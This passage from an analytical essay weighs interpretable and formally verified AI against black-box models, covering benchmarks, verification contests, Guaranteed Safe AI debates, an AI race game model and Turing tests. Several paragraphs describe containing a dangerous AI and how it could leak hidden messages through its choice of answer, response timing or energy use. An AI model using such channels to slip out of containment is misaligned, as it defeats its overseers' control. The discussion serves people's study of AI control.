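The pool of competitors changed between the two dates, so small movements mean little. But the leading neural network's expected win rate against the EBM rose from about 83% to about 98%.

Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. The benchmark also reports how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset. In October 2026 the average was about 21% for the EBM and 17% for LightGBM. If an EBM had an error of 10, the best available method would therefore be expected to have an error of about 8. LightGBM dates from 2017, so Rudin's claim looks fairly good against the black boxes available when she made it, but worse against those of 2026.

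The additive form may be part of the reason. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models stay competitive on spreadsheet-like data, particularly small datasets, but perform worse when interactions among many columns dominate. For example, if a drug is dangerous only for older patients with kidney disease who also take a second drug, no sum of separate curves will capture that.

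More flexible interpretable models might do better. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable that matched all the black-box baselines on two datasets and did slightly worse than the best of them on another. Whether it counts as interpretable is partly a matter of taste, because the term has no rigorous definition, as *No silver bullet* points out.

Rudin has a good objection to all leaderboards, which is that they keep the data fixed. In New York, a readable model helped because people used it to correct the data, and a benchmark with fixed data can't measure that benefit. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey from her group, repeats the point and still maintains that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* disagrees, saying that many interesting real-world problems are beyond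 intrinsically explainable models. The gap in predictive performance on structured data is probably modest for many purposes, but it has been growing. None of this evidence bears on condolence letters, which aren't tabular data.

### What the verification competition covers

Other researchers keep the neural network and try to prove things about it. Their tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a formal specification and a time limit. The tool has to prove that the network meets the specification or find an input for which it doesn't.

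The benchmarks include networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, predict power flows, detect malware and estimate how long an aircraft part will last. For image classifiers, the usual specification is that small enough changes to the pixels don't change the label. This property is useful, but a network can have it and still mislabel the picture.

One benchmark, safeNLP, involves language. It covers people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot and people asking for medical advice. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes. To make a specification, the designers rewrote a sentence in various ways, converted each version into numbers, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all. The tool must prove that the network assigns the correct class to every point in the box.

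So the proof covers only a filter that recognises a kind of question, not the language model that produced the numbers, rewordings that fall outside the box, or the chatbot's reply. An airline could use such a filter to recognise that a customer is asking about bereavement fares, but it would still have the same trouble answering.

The safeNLP networks have about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. The competition includes transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but two of them, which classify images, have only about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers shrank them because transformers are hard to verify, and the two networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

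Within these limits, the tools do well. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. But somebody had already written each of these problems in a form the tools could read, and a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it. Some benchmark designers also made their sets harder by removing the easy problems. Because the problems were selected in these ways, the 94% is not an estimate of how much AI behaviour people can verify.

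### Why the remaining average is biased

In the ten-task example, tasks 4 to 10 have no scores because the analyzable system can't do them. Leaving them out keeps only the tasks it is good at, and this selection bias makes its average too high. If the seven scores were missing at random, leaving them out would do little harm, because the other three would still give a fair, if rough, estimate of the gap.

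The size of the bias depends on how the system would have done on the missing tasks. Call that score u. The gap over all ten tasks is

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (70 − u)

The first part comes from the three shared tasks, where the gap is 3 points, and the second from the other seven, where the black-box model scores 70. If u is 0, the total is 49.9 points, as before. For the total to be 3, u has to be 67. Anyone who leaves out the seven tasks and reports 3 points as the overall gap is in effect assuming that the analyzable system would score 67 on tasks it can't attempt.

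This way of scoring also penalizes progress. Suppose engineers extend the analyzable system to task 4, where it scores 40, and its performance on the other tasks stays the same. Its average on shared tasks drops from 85 to 73.75, the black-box model's drops from 88 to 83.5, and the gap rises from 3 points to 9.75. The engineers could have narrowed the gap to 2 points by abandoning tasks 2 and 3 instead.

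The comparison becomes even more misleading if each system's average covers only the tasks it attempted. The analyzable system then scores 85 and the black-box model 75.4, so the analyzable system ranks higher even though it loses every shared task.

Leaving tasks out can also change how tools compare on real scores. In the verification competition, a tool called Bright entered 11 of the 24 main-track benchmarks and solved 2,048 of their 2,408 problems, or 85%. PyRAT entered all 24 and solved 2,679 of 3,373, or 79%. Bright looks better on these figures, but its rate falls to 61% when the benchmarks it skipped are included. The organisers give no points for an unsolved problem, whatever the reason, and PyRAT finished third and Bright seventh.

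### Reporting coverage and risk together

Researchers in selective prediction, which studies systems that may decline to answer, have a standard remedy. They report coverage, counted here in cases answered, alongside risk, the average error on those cases:

risk = (total error on answered cases) / (number of answered cases)

A medical classifier might answer only when it is very confident, which gives low risk and low coverage. As its designers lower the confidence threshold, it answers more cases and usually makes more mistakes. A risk–coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. A system can't improve its curve simply by refusing hard cases, because refusals reduce its coverage.

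For the ten tasks, we can define the error as 100 minus the score and let each system start with its strongest tasks:

| Coverage | Analyzable system's risk | Black-box model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 15 | 12 |
| 40% | cannot reach | 16.5 |
| 100% | cannot reach | 24.6 |

The misleading comparison above was between the analyzable system's risk at 30% coverage (15) and the black-box model's risk at 100% coverage (24.6). At every coverage level up to the point where the analyzable system's curve ends, the black-box model's risk is lower by 2 or 3 points.

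How confident a system should be before it answers depends on how serious a mistake would be. The verification competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. If a tool has probability p of being right, answering raises its expected score only when 10p is more than 150(1 − p), which means p must be above 93.75%. A task with less serious mistakes would justify answering far more often.

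Someone still has to choose the tasks for the curve, preferably before knowing which system can do them. If the list contains only power grids and supply chains, coverage will be high and the curve will look excellent. The curve also counts every task equally, although some are worth far more than others.

### Narrow claims and general ones

Hatfield-Dodds has a related complaint about how people argue for guaranteed safe AI. He says they defend its feasibility by presenting it as a method for closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He grants that the two claims often come from different people.

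They can also come from the same document. Dalrymple's thesis proposes starting with systems like electricity grids, where the science is known and the outcomes are predictable, but it also says that success in all three of its technical areas would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". Ammann excludes chatbots, but wants the approach to handle AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. Such systems would presumably do much of this through language.

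The objection seems right about any argument that uses power grids to show that an approach is feasible and general AI to show that it matters. But an advocate can avoid it by keeping the claim narrow. If someone claims only that verified controllers can run power grids about as well as black-box models can, it doesn't matter that the comparison left out tasks like writing condolence letters. Selection bias arises when people extend the result to the tasks they left out.

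The narrow claim can also matter even if it doesn't cover chatbots. Ammann expects much of the benefit to come from securing critical infrastructure, including software. A power station with provably secure software is harder for a rogue AI system to attack, even if nobody has proved anything about that AI system.

She proposes containing dangerous general AI by keeping it cut off from the world and releasing only outputs that pass a formal check. The basic form of this approach requires only a safety specification for the outputs.

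Ammann describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. In the heated room from earlier, a black-box model could run the heater, with the old thermostat as the backup. Before each step, a checker tests whether the thermostat could still keep the room between 15 and 25 degrees afterwards. Suppose the room is at 15.2 degrees and the model's next action is to leave the heater off for another tenth of a time unit. The room would cool to about 14.9, so the checker hands control to the thermostat, which turns the heater on. Nobody has to specify the model's goal or understand how it works.

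Containment gets harder when the AI system might use its outputs to send hidden messages. If 1,024 delivery schedules would all pass the check, the system's choice among them can carry up to 10 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But proving this requires a formal statement of what "correct" means, which is a task specification. So a safety specification is enough for the heater, but not for the strictest kind of containment. Ammann would also accept a looser version that caps the information in the choice instead of eliminating it.

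Containment is therefore a reasonable answer to Hatfield-Dodds on safety, at least for systems whose outputs people can check. It doesn't solve the problem of performance, because no formal check exists that could approve the letter to the grieving customer for release. A country that used only contained systems would have to do that work without AI, and how much value it lost would depend on how much of the economy is like the letter rather than the heater. One of Ammann's critics asked for an estimate of that fraction. The target in Dalrymple's thesis was more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI.

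## The view that the gap is the share of economic value out of reach

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is Ammann's defense of the approach. One commenter on the post, who had done part of a PhD on getting software to write programs from specifications, strongly doubted her claim that the approach should cope with AI systems capable of exploiting human psychology. If Ammann meant that nobody should build such systems, the commenter wanted her to say so directly. If she meant that people should use them only where they can formally verify that an answer is correct and that no other answer is, the commenter wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable work that leaves.

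Such a fraction would weight the blanks in the comparison by their economic value. In the ten-task example, if the system covered 10% of the value, 90% would be out of reach. Unlike an infinite gap, this share shrinks as engineers extend the system to more tasks. It also doesn't get worse when they add a task on which the system scores badly, as an average over shared tasks does.

### Dalrymple's estimate

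Dalrymple gave a figure in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked what would be technically possible if the world had to pause AI development. Dalrymple thought people could keep a superintelligent system in a container it couldn't escape for at least 20 or 30 years, and give it only problems with a single right answer. He guessed that tasks people could specify this way generate "somewhere around 5 to 12% of GDP". He called that a lot, but far less than unrestricted AI could offer.

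He gave no method for the estimate. We can't get the figure by adding up the sizes of the industries that suit the approach, because those industries also include work that doesn't suit it. A power company, for example, also answers complaints and negotiates with landowners.

The estimate also assumes that people have already done a great deal of work. They would have to state every problem in the language of a world model, and Dalrymple expects that many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, would have to audit that model with help from AI. The model wouldn't have to predict everything. It couldn't forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but people might use it to prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. So the 5 to 12% is the share people could specify given enough time, and the share they could specify today is presumably much smaller.

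### Why the answer has to be unique

Like Ammann, Dalrymple wants unique answers to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its choice. His example is designing a protective mask with a given cost, weight and filtering efficiency. Many designs would meet those requirements, so the specification adds a long ranked list of tiebreakers that nobody particularly cares about. The mask might need the smoothest possible shape, then the most uniform curvature among designs that tie on smoothness, and so on through perhaps 50 criteria. The AI system must supply a design and a proof that it is the single best one.

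If every design is a computer file of limited length, we can break any remaining ties by ending the list with "take the file that comes first in alphabetical order". Proving that no better design exists is much harder. A delivery company might be happy with any route within 1% of the shortest, but thousands of routes could qualify, so this rule requires the best route and a proof that it is the best. Dalrymple expects a superintelligent system to find such proofs. They could be too complicated for anyone to follow, as long as a program can check them and people can understand their assumptions.

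Tiebreakers don't help with the letter to the grieving customer. Choosing the shortest acceptable letter, and then the first in alphabetical order, would leave exactly one. But nobody can define which letters are acceptable, and without that definition these rules would probably select a blank page.

One reply to the commenter discussed the one bit that the AI system can still send by answering or declining, but did not estimate a fraction of the economy. It proposed limiting how many times people use the system, since a thousand questions could carry a thousand bits, enough for a sentence of about 125 characters. It also warned that the system could send information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.

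The 5 to 12% figure applies to the strictest form of containment, so it isn't an upper limit for analyzable approaches in general. A developer who accepted weaker guarantees, like the one for the black-box heater with a backup thermostat, could cover more of the economy.

### A share of GDP and a share of AI's value

The 5% target in Dalrymple's thesis and his later range measure different things, although the target looks like the bottom of that range. The target is the share of AI's benefit that a restricted version would keep, while the range estimates the share of existing output that comes from tasks people could specify.

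To convert one into the other, we need to know how much AI would improve each kind of work. Let s be the specifiable tasks' share of GDP. Suppose unconstrained AI would raise the output of those tasks by a proportion g and the output of all other tasks by h. Let q be the fraction of the gain g that the restricted system achieves. Then the share of AI's value that it keeps is

q × s × g / (s × g + (1 − s) × h)

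Here are some results for s = 10%, with gains invented for illustration:

| Gain on specifiable tasks (g) | Gain on other tasks (h) | Share kept if q = 1 | Share kept if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 53% | 26% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The last row is plausible if conventional software already handles the specifiable tasks well. Grid operators, for example, have had decades to improve their scheduling, so even a perfect AI controller might not add much. The middle row is plausible if AI progresses fastest where computers can check the results. Specifiable tasks could therefore make up a tenth of GDP and anywhere from about 1% to over half of AI's value.

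The formula also leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. If much of AI's value came from new products and services, today's GDP would be a poor guide to where that value lies. And the formula treats each task's value as independent of the others, even though a delivery schedule, for example, is worth nothing if nobody loads the vans.

The value of q matters because a system can attempt a task without doing it well. A verified controller that captures half of the possible gain keeps half as much value as one with the same coverage that captures all of it. But q can also exceed 1, as it did for An and colleagues' decision tree, which saved more energy than the black-box controllers. One aim of Dalrymple's programme was a certified controller that outperforms uncertified ones. In businesses that currently consider AI too unreliable to use, a black-box model's gain might be zero.

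### ARIA's model of an AI race

The 5% target is part of a plan for international cooperation. Under it, developers would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems could protect the world from rogue AI. After that, it would be safe to release AI without the restrictions. Dalrymple thought the major players might agree to the plan if it took less than 15 years and they kept more than 5% of AI's potential value in the meantime. He supported this view with a small game-theoretic model.

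Two players each choose between a "safe" design and a "mainstream" one. The payoffs run from 0, for an accident, to 1, for winning the race with mainstream AI that works as intended. An accident gives both players 0. The other assumptions are:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50%, and the safe design with probability 0.6%.
- If both players choose the same design, each has an even chance of winning.
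- A player who chooses the safe design alone wins only 5% of the time.
- The loser to a mainstream winner keeps 10% of the value. The loser to a safe winner keeps 99% of what the winner gets, because the safe design is supposed to benefit everyone.
- The safe design is worth a fraction α of the mainstream one, counting both the restricted years and the unrestricted ones that follow.

For a successful programme, Dalrymple puts α at about 66%. Each player's expected payoffs are then:

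| | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Choose mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players race, there is a 50% chance of avoiding an accident, in which case each player has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.1. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28. If only one player races, that player wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which contributes 0.475 to their expected payoff. The rare cases where the safe player wins and shares the benefits add another 0.03.

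With these payoffs, each player does best by copying the other. Against a safe opponent, a player gets 0.66 by choosing safe and 0.51 by racing. Against a racer, the payoffs are 0.08 for choosing safe and 0.28 for racing. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. As *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains, a stag hunt has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither player gains by switching alone. Both players cooperate in one, and neither cooperates in the other, which is the only equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma.

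The type of game depends on α. With Dalrymple's numbers, each player's payoff is 0.989α under mutual safety and 0.475 + 0.049α from racing against a safe opponent. The first is larger when α is above about 50.5%, which makes cooperation stable. Between 27.8% and 50.5%, both players prefer mutual safety to a mutual race, but each gains by racing if the other plays safe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 27.8%, mutual safety is worse than a mutual race, which Dalrymple calls "deadlock".

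### Why the length of the restriction matters more than the share

Dalrymple calculates α from two quantities. One is T, the number of years the restriction lasts. The other is α₀, the share of AI's value that players keep during those years. He discounts future value at 5.33% a year, the main US interest rate when he wrote, which makes each year worth γ = 1/1.0533 times the year before. The formula is

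α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

The term γᵀ is the fraction of total present value that comes from the years after the restriction ends. For a ten-year restriction, it is about 59%. So players who got nothing from AI for ten years would still keep 59% of its total value, because in the model they get full value in every later year. If they kept 16.9% during the ten years, α would rise to 66%.

Dalrymple compares three situations on a graph. The last two columns below follow from the formula and the payoffs:

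| Situation | Years of restriction | Share kept meanwhile | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% | 68% | Stag hunt |

(He gives the last share as 20% on the graph, 16.9% in the payoff calculation and 16.6% in a caption, but this moves α by less than two percentage points.)

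Nearly all of the improvement between the first two rows comes from the shorter restriction. If the programme had doubled the share from 3% to 6% and left the length at 30 years, α would have been 26%, which is still deadlock. If it had cut the length to 13 years and left the share at 3%, α would have been 52%, enough for a stag hunt.

We can also turn the formula around and ask how long a restriction could last before cooperation stopped being stable:

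| Share kept during the restriction | Longest stable restriction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.1 years |
| 5% | 14.2 years |
| 12% | 15.9 years |
| 20% | 18.5 years |
| 37% | 29.6 years |
| 51% | No limit |

So a plan that keeps 5% of AI's value can take about one extra year. A plan that took 15 years and kept exactly 5% would fall slightly short, with an α of 49%. If Dalrymple's 5 to 12% of GDP happened to equal the share of AI's value, going from the bottom of his range to the top would add less than two years.

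Under this model, a complete ban on superhuman AI for 13 years would also be a stable agreement. That is odd for a model meant to show the importance of "economic dividends along the way". The dividends might matter in ways the model leaves out, such as by giving politicians something to show voters, but the model's numbers don't depend on them much.

The share matters a lot if the work takes longer. Dalrymple recalls predicting in 2022 that his approach would take 5 to 10 years, while the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy expected 30 to 60. If Dalrymple was right, cooperation would be stable even with no economic return. Under Leahy's estimate, players would have to keep between 37% and 48% of AI's value during the restriction. The two could therefore agree on how much work can be specified and still disagree about whether the plan is viable.

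If the restriction never ends, γᵀ falls to zero and α equals the share α₀. A country that committed permanently to analyzable approaches would need to keep over half of AI's value for cooperation to be stable. A share of 5 to 12% is far below that and would lead to deadlock. The model supports restricted AI as a temporary measure, and it assumes that unrestricted AI is safe by the time the restriction ends.

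### How fragile the cooperative result is

Dalrymple calls his 50% figure for the accident risk "minimally confident", meaning that it commits him as little as possible either way and isn't an estimate. But it largely determines how much value the players need to keep. With his other numbers unchanged, cooperation is stable only if α is greater than about 1.01 times the chance that mainstream AI avoids an accident. So α has to be at least 50.5% if the accident risk is 50%, and at least 81% if the risk is 20%. At a 20% risk, a restriction that kept 12% of AI's value could last less than five years.

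Dalrymple acknowledges this sensitivity in the thesis. He plots the payoffs for different accident risks, using a discount rate of 1%. When the risk is low, the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. When mainstream AI is almost certain to cause an accident, there is no conflict, because each player is better off choosing safe whatever the other does.

By 2026 Dalrymple himself put the probability of catastrophe from AI below 5%. That figure includes risks such as biological attacks and a military first strike, so it differs from the accident risk in his model. But if the accident risk were 5%, players would have to keep 96% of AI's value. With a 12% share, the longest stable restriction would be about 11 months.

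The discount rate also affects α. A company in a hurry might discount the future at 15% a year instead of 5.33%. For a ten-year restriction that kept 20% of AI's value, α would then be 40%, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

A stag hunt also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because racing remains an equilibrium and each player has to guess what the other will do. In the payoff table, choosing safe gains 0.15 if the other player does the same and loses 0.20 if the other player races, so choosing safe is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 57% likely to cooperate. For the restriction of 13 years and 6%, the gain is only 0.03, which raises that threshold to 87%. Rival governments rarely trust each other that much, though inspections or shared proofs about each other's AI systems might help.

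### What became of the plan

Dalrymple no longer thinks the cooperative plan is feasible. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he cites reports of a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are used to make the most advanced chips. He thinks the project, whether or not it succeeds, gives China's leaders enough reason to expect success that they won't agree to slow down. He also says that coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but that the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. He thinks some players would now rather race than have everyone slow down, which is deadlock in the terms of his old model.

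He now expects many trustworthy AI systems to exist alongside some rogue ones, and wants formal tools to help the trustworthy ones prove things to each other and cooperate on defence. Under that plan nobody gives up black-box models, so the approach no longer requires giving up work that people can't specify. If people can specify only a small share of work, the tools would be less useful, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to break an agreement.

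ARIA also changed course in May 2026, when it replaced Dalrymple's thesis with one by Ammann, who now directs the programme. She considers timely international agreement less likely than before and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Her thesis has no model of competitiveness and no target share of AI's value, but it keeps the earlier criterion that an application could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

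People can check a figure like that. A grid operator can compare its costs before and after it installs a verified controller, whereas nobody can measure the potential value of unconstrained AI. The UK's GDP is roughly £3 trillion a year, so adding 1% would take about 60 applications worth £500 million each. But adding up applications gives only the value within reach. Calculating its share of the total would also require estimating how well black-box models do work that nobody can specify, such as writing letters to grieving customers, and what that work is worth.

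## The view that human judges can score every system

Most people can read two letters to a grieving customer and say which they would rather receive, even though nobody can define a good one. On this view, the blanks in the comparison are largely unnecessary, because a person can grade the analyzable system's reply and the black-box model's reply in the same way, even if nobody can prove that a reply is good without a specification.

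ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, is a clear test of the view that human judges can score every system. It matches what the user types against a list of patterns and fills in a template, typically turning "I am worried about my flight" into "How long have you been worried about your flight?" Anyone can trace a reply back to the rule that produced it. Researchers still enter ELIZA in Turing tests against modern language models.

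### ELIZA's score in the Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had judges chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, taking turns as judges and as the humans being judged.

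Some of the language models received only a short prompt telling them to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a "persona", which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games lasting 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human:

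| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | — |
| GPT-5 with persona | — | — | — | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | — |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | — |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | — |

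A machine that judges couldn't tell from a person would score about 50%. The study included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention, since judges who guessed at random would have picked it as the person half the time. They picked it in 23% of games, and less often when they had longer to talk. ELIZA, an analyzable system, therefore has a low score, but one well above zero, on conversation, a task with no formal specification.

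ELIZA's score was also the same in two earlier studies. It scored 22% in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), just ahead of the best prompt for GPT-3.5, at 20%. It scored 22% again in Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), where GPT-4 scored 54%. Judges in those studies talked to one partner at a time and recognised real people as human only about two-thirds of the time, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from later tests.

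At the bottom of the table, ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 without a persona wasn't significantly better than ELIZA in either group. This is odd because hardly anyone would conclude that ELIZA is about as useful as GPT-4o.

### What a pass rate measures

Jones and Bergen think a pass rate measures how well a system fits the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

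That makes it a poor measure of customer service. A chatbot could improve its pass rate by knowing less about refunds.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) repeated the test in Finnish. They ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, expecting it to do worse than models had done in English. Judges identified the human correctly in 17 games and wrongly in 16, and were undecided in three. This met the researchers' criterion for passing, but with so few games the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers didn't include ELIZA or any other weak system, so it is harder to rule out that the judges were bad at the task.

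The comparison would be more useful if judges answered a different question, such as which of two replies they would rather get from an airline. The rest of the set-up could stay the same, and the comparison could still include ELIZA.

### From verdicts to ratings

Judges' choices between pairs can also produce Elo ratings, like the ones in *TabArena*. We can turn the Elo formula around to get the rating difference D from a win rate p:

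D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

In the five-minute Turing tests, ELIZA beat real people 23% of the time, which puts it about 210 points below them. GPT-4.5 with a persona beat them 73% of the time, which puts it about 173 points above. The difference is 383 points, so the formula predicts that judges would pick GPT-4.5 over ELIZA about 90% of the time in a direct matchup. This is only a prediction, and it assumes that a single number describes how human each system seems. But it gives a finite gap between a fully analyzable system and a black-box model on an open-ended task.

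Ratings can still be infinite. A thermostat in a Turing test would lose every game, and the formula gives a system with no wins an infinitely low rating. After 100 straight losses, we could say only that its chance of winning is probably below 3%, which would put it at least 600 points behind its opponents.

ELIZA's rating has a similar problem if some of its wins came from careless judges. If 46% of all verdicts were coin flips, half of those would go to ELIZA and account for its entire 23% win rate. It would then have won none of the games that judges took seriously, and its true rating would also be infinitely low. The reasons judges gave suggest that many of them chose ELIZA deliberately, but a rating becomes sensitive to careless verdicts when one side rarely wins, so the win rate is safer to report.

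### Scoring without judges

Log loss is a measure that needs neither judges nor a specification. It works for any program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, from a table of word counts to a large neural network. (Language models actually predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) For a text of N words, it is

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | earlier words)

where p is the probability the program gave to the word that actually came next. Lower is better. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give this formula as the standard training objective for models that predict one word at a time.

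Suppose a condolence letter says "I am so sorry for your loss". A word-count model predicts each word from only the one before it. If "loss" followed "your" 20 times out of 100 in its collection of letters, the model gives "loss" a probability of 0.2, for a log loss of 1.61. A neural network that uses the whole sentence might give it 0.9, for a log loss of 0.11. Log loss therefore scores both systems on the same letter without anyone having to define what makes a letter good.

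Log loss also becomes infinite if a program gives zero probability to a word that then appears. The usual remedy is to give every word at least a little probability. If the word-count model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a word it has never seen after "your" gets a loss of 13.8. That is a large loss for one word, but it has little effect on the average over a long text.

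The main limitation of log loss is that it measures how well a program predicts what people wrote, which isn't the same as writing well. If a reply about bereavement fares says to apply "after" the trip instead of "before", only one word is wrong, so the average loss barely changes, but that error cost Jake Moffatt hundreds of dollars. Log loss also can't score ELIZA, which produces replies without assigning probabilities to them. Human judges can score ELIZA, but log loss is better for comparing language models that differ mainly in how readable their internals are.

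### Language models that people can read

ELIZA is a weak representative of analyzable approaches, since nobody has recently tried very hard to build a competitive chatbot from hand-written rules. Language models designed to be interpretable are stronger candidates. Rudin argued that models can be made interpretable while sacrificing little accuracy, but her argument was about structured data, so we can't infer from it whether the same is true for language.

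One design, the concept bottleneck, forces the model's information through a layer of named concepts, such as "apology" or "medical advice", before the model produces an answer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, report that theirs is competitive with black-box models at classifying text, and sometimes better. They also use the design to generate text, which they describe as the harder task. Concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy because the task may depend on information that the chosen concepts leave out, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026).

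Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs tried this on a larger scale. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The score for each possible next word is a sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added. On average, the model scored within about 10% of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

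It is hard to say how much of that 10% deficit comes from making the model interpretable, because the other models' extra training would have put them ahead anyway. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training models of many sizes with and without the concept layer. They found that the layer lowered performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. These are a developer's results for its own design, and the 10% comparison is with small open models instead of the best available ones, but the gap still looks far from infinite.

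In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make more of the model readable. They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the numbers that connect one part of a network to another) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, and looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar log loss.

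The circuit for closing quotations has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records whether the mark was single or double. A later part of the model attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. By Leike's measure, that is an alignment tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best models. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models. That strengthens the case that sparse models are readable, but it doesn't reduce the computation they need.

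Much of the difference in cost between the two projects probably comes from how much they try to explain. Steerling-8B's concept layer makes up 4% of its parameters. The network underneath, which determines how strongly each concept is active, is still a large transformer. Gao and colleagues want to understand the connections inside the network itself.

### Interpretable and still wrong

None of these models comes with a proof that it does its task correctly. One of the sparse models gets a task wrong in a way that Gao and colleagues could predict by reading its circuit.

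The task was to close a list in Python, which takes one bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another list. The model estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. This usually works, but a long list dilutes the average. So the researchers made a nested list very long, and the model closed it with one bracket instead of two. The same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

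The rule "close every open bracket" is easy to specify formally, and a verifier would reject this model. The researchers benefited from using interpretability to learn where to look for the failure, but a mechanism can be readable and still be bad.

The explanations are also incomplete. To test a circuit, Gao and colleagues froze the rest of the model at its average activity and checked that the model could still do the task on sample inputs. This is good evidence about those inputs, but it doesn't cover every possible program. They worked through only three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. They also warn that more capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

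An open-ended task has no specification to check the mechanism against. Steerling-8B might show that "sympathy" and "refund policy" both contributed to an airline's reply to a grieving customer. The airline would still need someone to read the reply and decide whether it was kind and correct.

### Experts grading professional work

Researchers have started to grade AI systems by professional standards on much larger pieces of open-ended work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, 220 of which are public. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were already approaching experts in the quality of their work.

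*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that gives a much less flattering picture. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, animated adverts and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share that passes is called the "automation rate".

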